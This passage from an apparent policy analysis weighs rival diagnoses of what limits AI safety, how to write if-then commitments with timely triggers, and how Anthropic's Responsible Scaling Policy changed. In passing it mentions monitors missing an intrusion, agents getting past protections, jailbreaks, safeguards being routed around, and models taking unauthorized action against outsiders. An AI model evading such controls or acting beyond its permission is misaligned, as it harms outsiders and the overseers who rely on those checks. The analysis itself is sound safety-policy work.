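If *r* is below 1, the gains die out. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so it would increase the original gain by only 11% to 25%. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### The points on which they part

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, but they also describe different goals. Amodei's extra year or two is meant to reduce the risk greatly, and Lifland's many years to make it very small. Cutting a 20% risk to 5% would achieve the first goal but not the second. Since Amodei also believes that very small risks are achievable, the different goals explain only part of the dispute.

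They also need to know how much time the American lead can buy. Westover puts the lead at several months, which is less than even Amodei wants. But a slowdown can last longer than the lead if Chinese research is slower than American research. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is *D* months away at full American speed. China is behind by *L* months of American progress and moves at a fraction *c* of full American speed. China then reaches the dangerous level in (*D* + *L*)/*c* months, so the longest delay that still keeps the United States from falling behind is

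extra time = (*D* + *L*)/*c* − *D*.

With *D* = 12 and *L* = 6:

| Chinese speed as a share of full American speed | China reaches the level after | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 36 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 72 months | 60 months |

In this example, Amodei's year or two is possible without China's agreement if Chinese research runs at 50% to 75% of American speed. Five years would require 25%. Forethought's compute argument implies about 50%, but the open-weight lag has shown no clear trend, which suggests that Chinese developers have recently kept pace with American ones. Westover thinks much of their progress comes from following American work, in which case they would slow down if the Americans did. An extra year or two therefore seems plausible if export controls hold, but using all of it would leave the United States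 with no lead.

Starting the American slowdown early gains more time if Chinese research slows down only when American research does. Suppose Chinese research keeps pace until the American slowdown begins and then runs at half speed. Delaying the slowdown until the danger is six months away would cut the extra time from 24 months to 18. If Chinese research ran at half speed all along, the delay would not reduce the extra time, because the American lead would grow from 6 months to 9 in the meantime.

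Some people nevertheless want careful companies to race ahead first, then use their lead to work on safety at the last moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan would have much the same result as openly racing to dominate. Any group that believes it is the responsible one could justify the same plan. If several groups followed it, they would reach the dangerous level sooner, and perhaps none of them would gain a lead.

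The best time for a slowdown depends partly on whether safety research speeds up as AI becomes more capable. Fist and Khan describe an Anthropic experiment in which AI models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This is encouraging, but progress on this problem was measured by a score that the models could work to improve. Work that needs human judgment may speed up much less, as Anthropic's vetting backlog suggests.

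Capability research is speeding up too. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that by May, Anthropic said Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. If AI triples the speed of both kinds of research, a year of safety work takes four months, but so does a year of capability progress. Safety research catches up with capability research only if AI speeds it up more or if companies hold capabilities back. The current evidence slightly favors Lifland, because AI seems to help most with work that a computer can check.

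The sceptics also disagree with everyone who fears runaway progress. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, and Fist and Khan noted that Epoch AI's index had shown none by August. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled weakens that part of the sceptics' case. But a company can double its pace once without starting a self-sustaining loop, so Naam's main claim could still be right.

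### What the four tests show

The evidence from 2026 is uneven:

| Diagnosis | Price | Movement | Bypass | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of training | A month's freeze improved Anthropic's training environments | Researchers use AI to do safety work faster | AI did well on a safety problem that took only days |
| International coordination | Governments have given up little for it | It has not changed enough to compare | Plans for a US slowdown avoid needing China's consent | Steps that need fewer parties have advanced further |
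| Convincing safety cases | Anthropic is opening its work to outside evaluators | A test of GPT-6 Astra before its release was hard to interpret | Proposed compute limits need no safety case | Anthropic's environments that needed manual review were among the last to resume |
| A workable pacing mechanism | Employees asked for one, at little expense to themselves | No pacing law has produced results to compare | Anthropic is adopting parts of its proposal without a law | Outside evaluators, who need no agreed speed limit, came early |
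| Defenders' use of AI | Responders were strained and repairs fell behind | AI found many more flaws, but few had recorded fixes | Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model when OpenAI's safeguards blocked it | No good comparison |
| Control of agents | OpenAI accepted about 20% more computing for some training | ChatGPT's setup could reduce attacks by a factor of more than 100 | No clear example | The July attacks came from models running without their usual safeguards |

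The case for control has the best movement evidence, because OpenAI could compare the same model with and without protections. But that evidence comes from present models. Anthropic's reasoning monitors have already missed one real intrusion, and a more capable model might get past them more often. So control could be the binding constraint on preventing another attack like July's but not on keeping superintelligence safe.

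There is good evidence of what developers will give up for more time, but poor evidence of whether more time improves safety work, because Anthropic changed several things at once during its freeze. A direct test would give two similar safety teams the same staff and compute but different deadlines.

The dependence test shows that international coordination is scarce. A single company could bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Cooperation among American companies has run into antitrust law. Amodei mentions steps toward a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents, while China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). But international coordination is the binding constraint only if Lifland is also right that the slowdown must last for years.

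The Astra test supports Westover's diagnosis. UK AISI's simulations left it unclear whether the model would attack real targets, and a better test could have settled the question. OpenAI released the model anyway, which also fits Westover's fear that developers will go ahead when the evidence is ambiguous. However, OpenAI may have relied on other safeguards.

The mechanism diagnosis has the weakest support. Nobody has tried and failed to enforce a clear pacing law, so it is hard to tell so far whether the obstacle is the lack of a design or of political will. Anthropic's voluntary steps suggest that companies can start without a complete design, but they don't show that rivals will follow.

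### Observations that would favor each diagnosis

By the end of 2027, the rival diagnoses could lead to different results:

| Diagnosis | Observation in its favor | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | Models developed more slowly, with the same safety staff, do better on alignment tests that developers have not seen | Companies delay new models, and the same failures return as often as before |
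| International coordination | China closes most of the gap during a US slowdown while the main alignment problems remain open | The US lead survives a long slowdown and researchers solve those problems |
| Convincing safety cases | Independent teams disagree about the same model, or a model they approved causes serious harm | The teams agree, and their predictions about the model prove accurate |
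| A workable pacing mechanism | A pacing rule takes effect and capabilities rise as fast as before, because companies reclassify their work | A simple rule works, or governments reject a well-designed one |
| Defenders' use of AI | Losses fall most where defenders adopt AI and install fixes fastest | The worst harm comes from an internal model or a threat with no available defense |
| Control of agents | Incidents per comparable run fall at companies with strong control, even as models improve | Agents get past protections that a company applied properly |
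| Self-improvement too weak to run away | AI does more of the research while independent indexes rise no faster | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in compute |

Some of these observations would be only weak evidence. Suppose Amodei's and Lifland's diagnoses are equally likely, and the US lead is 60% likely to survive a six-month slowdown if Amodei is right and 30% if Lifland is. If the lead survived, the probability of Amodei's diagnosis would rise from 50% to 67%. Six months is too short to find out whether alignment takes two years or ten, so progress on specific alignment problems would be more informative. Researchers would have to name those problems in advance.

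Investigators would also have to trace a major attack to its causes before it could favor any diagnosis. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. An attack that used a downloadable model against systems whose owners had not installed available fixes would suggest that resilience is the binding constraint, while one that used stolen weights would point to developer security.

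### Diagnoses that can be right together

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a domestic slowdown is enough to make the risk very small, but their views on the next step are compatible. Another month of domestic restraint may help even if safety eventually requires a treaty, and a treaty may achieve little without China. Lifland and colleagues suggest that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then expand it into international coordination.

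Westover's and Leicht's diagnoses also fit together. A safety gate needs a reliable way to judge a model's safety, so weak risk evaluation is one reason pacing lacks a workable mechanism. Input limits don't require this judgment. A speed limit needs only a measure of capability, which is easier to produce than proof of safety, though METR's wide range for Anthropic's pace shows even this measure is imprecise. Better risk evaluation would therefore help most with safety gates, and better compute auditing with input limits.

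Saxe and Amodei are mainly concerned with different dangers, so resilience can be the binding constraint for hacking skills that have already spread, while time is the binding constraint for controlling future models. Their remedies conflict when a new closed model could help defenders but its developer wants to hold it back. Giving a wide range of defenders access would reduce the conflict. Leicht adds that someone can oppose strict safety rules and still support pacing, because slower progress gives society and defenders time to react.

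The deepest conflict is between Kapoor and Narayanan, who think control can keep pace with capabilities, and Lifland, who thinks only years of slowdown can make superintelligence safe. Both sides still want to prevent AI from building its successors without human oversight. Fist and Khan propose agreeing on thresholds at which companies would have to move resources from the riskiest automated research to safety, resilience and useful applications. Someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate enough to reach those thresholds can accept such a rule, because they expect it never to take effect.

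## Writing an if-then commitment that triggers in time

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea of if-then commitments with METR in 2023, described how to write one in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In the first, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

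A complete if-then commitment includes a threshold (which Karnofsky calls a tripwire), a test that gives early warning of it, the safeguards, and someone to verify them. Many public promises lack some of these parts. For example, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise includes a response but no test, and outsiders can't observe what the company believes.

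### Choosing the threshold

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. His rough threshold is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. AI that helps with fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defenses after the first cases, before the losses became very large.

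The commitment should also cover safeguards that are hard to build. If a cheap, quick measure would remove most of the risk, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a trigger. The description of the trigger also has to be specific enough for evaluators to design a test around it.

Karnofsky proposes six candidates. Two involve helping with chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for moderately resourced state programs. Two more are greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's cyber operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. He offers the list as a starting point for debate, and he thinks the method is better suited to dangers that safeguards can prevent in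 advance than to harms that build up through many small incidents.

### The weapons adviser, from trigger to response

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still also want to make them. A model with that expertise would make it available to anyone who could use the model freely.

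He describes the person receiving the advice as college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no deep relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

The example needs two safeguards because a user might jailbreak the model (find prompts that get around its refusals) or a thief might steal the weights. If the developer can't protect both the deployed model and the stored weights, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

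Karnofsky suggests designing the tests by starting with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test evaluators could run within a year or so, and working down to easier ones. Here, amateurs would try to complete a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon, with the model's help. If they succeeded, no practical test could provide further reassurance, so the developer should assume the model may well be dangerous.

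Evaluators can then design proxies for the limit eval that are easier to run. One way is to let amateurs message a human expert who plays a future AI. The transcripts show where advice matters most, and evaluators can write quick questions that test those points, such as asking a model to diagnose a problem from a photograph of someone's work.

A draft along these lines could read:

| Part | Draft wording |
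|---|---|
| Threshold | The model's advice would give a determined amateur more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| Trigger | The model answers questions from the transcripts about as well as the human expert did |
| Response | The company runs the limit eval and starts completing both safeguards |
| If the safeguards are late | The company pauses development before a model reaches the threshold, and does not deploy or store one that has reached it |
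| Verification | Outside testers try to extract the advice and steal the weights, and report to the company's board and a regulator |

Suppose a model matches the expert in March. The company tells its auditors, starts the limit eval and assigns staff to the safeguards. If in June amateurs with the model do no better than a control group, the company has lost only some money and staff time. If they do much better, it doesn't release the model to the public until the outside testers have failed to defeat both safeguards.

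The draft should also specify how hard the testers must try. If they make 200 independent attempts to extract the advice and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The company would need many more test attempts, or a way to ban attackers after a few tries.

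Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to help work out the details, but he didn't expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought if-then commitments would eventually need qualified outside auditors and regulation.

### How early the trigger must fire

A trigger has to fire while there is still time to build the safeguard. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, evaluators test it every *g* months, and the safeguard takes *b* months to build. In the worst case, capability passes the trigger level just after a test. The next test detects this *g* months later, and the company finishes the safeguard *b* months after that. Capability has then doubled (*g* + *b*)/*d* times, so

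danger level ÷ trigger level = 2<sup>(*g* + *b*)/*d*</sup>.

If capability doubles every four months, tests are three months apart and the safeguard takes twelve months, the trigger must be 2<sup>15/4</sup>, or about 13 times, below the danger level. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Case | Months to cover | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 | 13 times |
| Monthly tests | 13 | 9.5 times |
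| Safeguard takes six months | 9 | 4.8 times |
| Capability doubles every two months | 15 | 181 times |
| Safeguard already in place | 3 | 1.7 times |

The formula works only for a measure that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon. If a model became dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work, the trigger would be about 12 hours. For a measure that rises in a straight line, the margin is a number of points, so an index that rises 2 points a month needs a margin of 30 points to give the same 15 months.

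Errors in the tests require a larger margin. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. Allowing for an error of that size would raise the margin from 13 to 74 and lower the trigger from 12 hours to about two. If evaluators need a month to run and interpret a test, the original margin also rises, from 13 to 16.

Growth can also speed up after the trigger fires. A margin of 13 allows for 3.75 doublings, which take 15 months at the original pace but only seven and a half if capability starts doubling every two months. The company would then reach the danger level before finishing the safeguard. Drafters should therefore use the fastest doubling time they consider plausible, especially for a threshold that concerns AI speeding up its own development.

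A company can use a smaller margin if it promises to slow down when the trigger fires. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Doing so during the twelve months of construction would reduce the margin in the original example from 13 to 4.8. Stopping capability growth completely during those months would reduce it to 1.7, because the margin would only have to cover the three months between tests. But the model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments, which rules out runaway progress from better software alone. If AI could improve itself through software alone, slowing compute might achieve much less.

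Writing two triggers therefore makes sense. If the danger level is 160 hours, a trigger at 12 hours could start work on the safeguard, and another at 95 hours could stop further development if the safeguard wasn't ready. Some false alarms from the early trigger are acceptable because it starts only preparation.

### When the safeguard takes years

The method is meant for safeguards that need long preparation, but it works badly for the slowest of them, most clearly strong security for model weights. Karnofsky notes that this security requires many different practices, and that one weak link can undermine the rest. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, warns that information security could take years to build.

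If that work took three years, with the other assumptions unchanged, the margin would be 2<sup>39/4</sup>, or about 860. For a danger level of 160 hours, the trigger would be a time horizon of 11 minutes. Frontier models passed that level long ago, so the commitment would require building to start now.

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) reports that some companies reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter, METR's policy director, that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean stopping research and moving all 30 people to security. People also disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state out at all, or for how long.

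Painter nevertheless thinks such commitments help, because managers may otherwise see security as good publicity with little connection to their products. With a written rule, they can see that security could one day become the "rate-limiting step" in building better models, so they hire for it earlier. His claim is plausible and rests partly on what he has seen at companies METR advises. But hiring early doesn't guarantee that a company will finish the security work in time.

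For safeguards that take this long to build, a better commitment sets dates for intermediate steps, regardless of what the models can do. A company might promise to restrict access to its weights within three months and to pass an outside break-in test within a year. The if-then part can cover what happens if the company misses a date. Small companies would also benefit from ready-made security tools, which Painter asked security researchers to work on.

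### Triggers other than capability

By early 2025, Painter could already see capability tests becoming harder to make. METR had designed AI research tasks that would take researchers at leading labs eight hours, and models did about as well as the humans did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that some triggers might have to use incident reports, or measures of how much a company uses AI in its own research. The same form can cover the other signals that analysts use to diagnose constraints:

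| Trigger | What a commitment could say | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | If a model takes unauthorized action against a real outsider, the company stops comparable runs within a day. It resumes after outside investigators have found the cause and tested the repair | Companies have a reason not to look |
| A weight theft | If there is credible evidence of a theft, the company warns the government and defenders within a day. It trains nothing more capable on the same systems until outside testers fail to repeat the break-in | Thieves may leave no evidence |
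| A shrinking open-weight lag | If the lag for a dangerous skill falls below the time defenders need, closed developers give them access as soon as testing begins, and governments pay for more repairs | Analysts can measure a completed lag only after the open model appears |
| A lost lead | If a rival with weaker safeguards comes within three months on a named index, the company may shorten its delays after telling the government and public why. It keeps its misuse filters and weight protection | Rivals may hide their best models, and companies may exaggerate the threat |

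An incident trigger can discourage testing. Westover argues that rules blocking dangerous deployments have this problem, because they give companies a reason not to release models or run them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests. The commitment should therefore require a minimum amount of testing and regular searches of old records. A company that skipped a search would have to respond as if it had found an incident.

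An unexplained transfer of data or a successful break-in by friendly testers should be enough to trigger a commitment about stolen model weights. The trigger should not require proof that someone has the weights, because that proof may come only when the thief uses them. The response can't recover the stolen copy, so its purpose is to warn people outside the company and prevent the next theft.

The threshold in an open-weight trigger matters a lot. If it is set at twelve months because defenders need that long, the estimated lag of four to eight months in 2026 would already have set off the trigger. The party making the commitment must also be able to carry out the response, such as sharing access with defenders sooner.

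Developers of open models could also promise not to publish the weights of any model above a threshold. Karnofsky sees a case for this but does not treat it as automatic, because some risks might justify stronger security for closed models but not giving up the benefits of open ones.

The lost-lead trigger, by contrast, loosens a commitment. Karnofsky calls this an escape clause and suggests it to avoid handicapping responsible companies. Painter thinks developers will quite likely feel pressure to break their own limits because a rival is doing so. In his version, a company that uses the clause must notify the authorities, call for government action and tell employees and the public that the danger is now real. This prevents the company from pretending it still has the risk under control.

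The clause should also define what counts as a lead, because a company free to choose among measures could probably find one that excused it from the commitment. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the US lead over China in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Parrack argues that the lead in compute matters more.

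### When safeguards may be relaxed

A commitment should say in advance how its restrictions end. Otherwise the company has to make that decision when it is under the most pressure to resume. One good reason to relax a safeguard is a false alarm, for instance if amateurs gain nothing from the model in a well-run limit eval. Another is a cheaper safeguard that outside testers find equally strong.

The danger can also fall because of changes outside the company. Karnofsky notes that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis and other key materials might make some weapons infeasible even with expert advice. A company could then relax some filters, even though its model would be as capable as before. The passing of time alone should not count as such a change, since an old model's weights can still be dangerous.

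The exit level should be lower than the trigger. If a 12-hour horizon were both the trigger and the exit level for a safeguard, small revisions to a model's estimated horizon, such as from 12 hours to 11, could switch the safeguard on and off. An exit level of 8 hours, confirmed by two evaluators, would prevent this. Irreversible steps, such as publishing weights, need even stronger evidence than removing a filter, which a company can restore.

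Ending a pause creates a different problem if the company kept improving its algorithms while it delayed training. The improvements build up into what Lifland calls a "software overhang", and the company can use them all at once when training resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

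In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so it would grow threefold during a six-month delay that affected only training. The first model trained after the delay could then use three times as much effective compute as the last one before it. It would be safer to split that increase into three steps of about 1.44 times each, with a full set of tests after each step.

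*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable limits for a similar reason. Nobody knows exactly when slowing down will help most, so a complete stop may come too early. It favors caps that rise at a controlled rate or taxes that vary. It suggests a hard cap on research compute for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and a progressive tax for those that grow more smoothly with capability.

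### Conditional rules and limits that always apply

Lifland distinguishes conditional pacing, which applies only while some condition holds, from unconditional pacing, which applies the same limit throughout. Safety-case-based pacing is conditional. A company has to argue that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and if outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has answered their concerns.

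Westover doubts that auditors can judge these arguments reliably. Even with a perfect test for whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm, he argues, blocking only dangerous deployments would be a mistake. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms before it had built anything dangerous. Waiting until danger is near is also risky because a company, like a driver braking near a cliff, may take longer to stop than expected.

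A well-written commitment can address some of these problems. Its safety margin allows for the time it takes to stop, and Karnofsky's example already covers the security of stored weights. But a margin calculated from past growth is too small if progress suddenly speeds up, and protecting weights does not necessarily protect algorithms.

Like Carlsmith, Westover thinks rivals will doubt a company's promise to stop later, and this objection is harder to answer. If a company slows down now, its rivals can see that it has given something up, which makes a wider slowdown easier to negotiate.

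He also warns that auditors could favor some companies over others, and that a safety-case rule might stop development for too long. Limits on inputs leave less room for favoritism because they apply the same number to every company. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |
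| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research | About two months to full automation of AI research |
| Wait 14 days before doing so | About two weeks to full automation of AI research |
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Two to three days to dangerous capabilities |

The estimates are rough, and they refer to different milestones. The waiting-period figures also assume that companies apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Still, the difference between the last two rows is informative. A company that delays a training run can continue its research in the meantime, while a waiting period prevents it from using its newest model to speed that research up. (Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay.)

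A compute cap also slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has a larger effect later, when each new model would speed up research more. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (November 2026), elifland and romeo rated caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and thought a combination would be best if politics allowed it. They also noted that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger prefers blocking the internal use of new models, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

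Supporters of each measure say that it is not enough by itself. Dean and Larsen say that a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

The best argument for conditional rules is that they impose little burden if the danger does not appear. Someone who thinks AI will never be a competent weapons adviser has to accept only testing, while someone who thinks it will be one soon can expect safeguards soon. A compute cap, by contrast, slows useful products whether or not the danger is real.

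Conditional rules can also put the effort where it matters most. Lifland and colleagues accept that a constant compute cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when it is worth less. A good safety-case rule would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run system of risk limits ideal, but think it needs more preparation than a cap and is easier for companies or a hostile government to corrupt.

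Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger appears, a fixed limit costs *C*, and a catastrophe costs *M*. A conditional rule costs 2% of *C* for testing, plus the full *C* if the trigger fires. If the tests miss a real danger a quarter of the time, the expected costs are

fixed limit that always works: *C*

conditional rule: 0.17*C* + 0.05*M*.

The conditional rule has the lower expected cost unless a catastrophe is more than about 17 times as costly as the limit, or about nine times if the tests miss half of real dangers. Losing control of AI would surely be far above both thresholds, which favors the fixed limit. But if the fixed limit prevents only half of catastrophes, its expected cost becomes *C* + 0.1*M*, and the conditional rule is better at either rate of missed dangers. For the worst dangers, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether tests or fixed limits fail more often,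 and nobody has good data on either.

Waiting periods weaken the case for purely conditional rules because they have some of the same appeal to sceptics. A company that must use older models for AI research during the waiting period loses little if new models barely speed up that research, but is slowed considerably if they speed it up a great deal. Auditors also don't have to decide whether any model is dangerous.

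Conditions on risk need careful wording too. Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting each of three companies to about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, that adds up to a 42% chance, close to their target of 40%. But if the slowdown stretches the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit allows a 60% chance. A limit on the total risk would avoid allowing companies more risk because they slowed down.

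A government could combine the two approaches by starting with a compute cap or waiting period and relaxing it when a company provides strong evidence of safety. Auditors would still have to check for hidden compute, and companies would still press them to accept weak evidence. But if the auditors couldn't agree, the limit would stay in place, whereas development would continue at full speed under a rule that restricts a company only after auditors find danger.

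## How if-then commitments have held up since 2023

Anthropic became the first AI company to put if-then commitments in writing when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven others have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organization. Anthropic's policy has the longest record and a public log of its changes, so it best shows how such commitments hold up when they become hard to keep. The company kept the ones it could meet with reasonable effort. It dropped the most demanding one, a commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready, before ever having to act on it.

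### The original promise

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the day. ASL-3 required stricter protections against misuse and theft for models that could, for example, help people make dangerous weapons. When a model reached the threshold for the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards in place or else pause training or delay release. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

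Anthropic expected staff to build safeguards in time because the policy made them a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that each threshold would give it a chance to persuade governments to act. It knew that one company probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, such as protecting a model from misuse by states, and hoped governments would be helping by then. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

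The promise always had an escape clause. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the clause much broader. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

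The first version also had a numerical safety margin. Anthropic aimed to catch a model while it was still a factor of six in effective compute short of a threshold, and it tested after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model enters the warning zone just after one test and has used up a factor of four by the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the time left is

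12 × log 1.5 ÷ log 9 ≈ 2.2 months.

At double the pace of progress, it is about one month. That was enough time to finish a nearly ready safeguard, but not to start one.

Anthropic didn't fully apply even this margin. In a review of the policy's first year, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the factor of six, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The delay was minor, but the margin was the part of the policy meant to make the trigger fire early. Version 2.0 replaced the figure with a general duty to show that models were far enough from the thresholds, because Anthropic thought the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer.

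### What Anthropic kept in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether to pause.

This is the policy's main success. Anthropic says the need to comply pushed it to develop classifiers, filters that screen what users send and what the model answers. Only the company can know what it would have built otherwise, but the claim is plausible because building the filters was a definite task and a launch depended on it.

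The record on security is more mixed. About a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company didn't need the exemption.

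In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. The promise was meant to keep the company from reaching ASL-3 without knowing what would require it to stop next. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had cited a commitment of this kind when he defended the policy against an early critic, in an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

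Anthropic still promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it has not applied them everywhere. It ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved several of its earlier promises into the second group.

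| Under the older policy | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | Still a promise by Anthropic alone |
| Pause development and deployment if the required safeguards are not ready | Dropped. Anthropic may still choose to pause, and promises to delay only in certain cases that depend on its competitors |
| At higher thresholds, security against theft by states, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels | A recommendation for the industry |
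| A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | No such threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at a higher one |
| Safeguards set out for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards set out for the next level only |

Anthropic's first reason for giving up the promise was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger depends on every developer, so one company that stops while reckless rivals continue could leave the world less safe. The argument is serious, but it wasn't new in 2026, and the escape clause already dealt with it. The policy also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the promise in anticipation of the problem.

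The second reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, and a company that isn't sure it has crossed a threshold has a weak case for asking anyone else to act. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

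This is good evidence against using thresholds to rally governments, but weaker evidence against the pause promise. In May 2025 Anthropic showed that a company can treat a threshold as crossed when it is unsure, and it could have kept that rule for the harder safeguards too. The difference was how hard the safeguards were to implement. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cites RAND's judgment that security at RAND's fifth level is not currently possible.

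The remaining reason is that burdensome consequences give a company a motive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold, which misleads the public about the risk. Later events fit this argument. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026, less than nine months after such a declaration stopped requiring a pause. Under the older policy, a closely related threshold would have required much stronger security. The timing isn't proof, because Anthropic was also selling shares and had legal reasons to tell investors what it knew. But an honest declaration with mild consequences may be more useful than a strict rule that nobody admits has been triggered.

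Anthropic offered transparency in place of the pause promise. It publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. It grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. By April it had met two of them by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing a report on data retention, and in October it met its goal for testing its own filters almost three months early. That's a decent start, but Anthropic chooses the goals, so meeting them early could mean either that it worked hard or that it set easy targets.

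Four more revisions followed by July, making five versions in under five months, which is a lot for a document that outsiders are supposed to hold a company to. Besides the changes to thresholds, version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by allowing the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular-clearance staff as before, because some of the contents had become too sensitive to share widely.

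### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown the world that the danger was real. A report that admits to high risk while justifying a release won't get the same reaction. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

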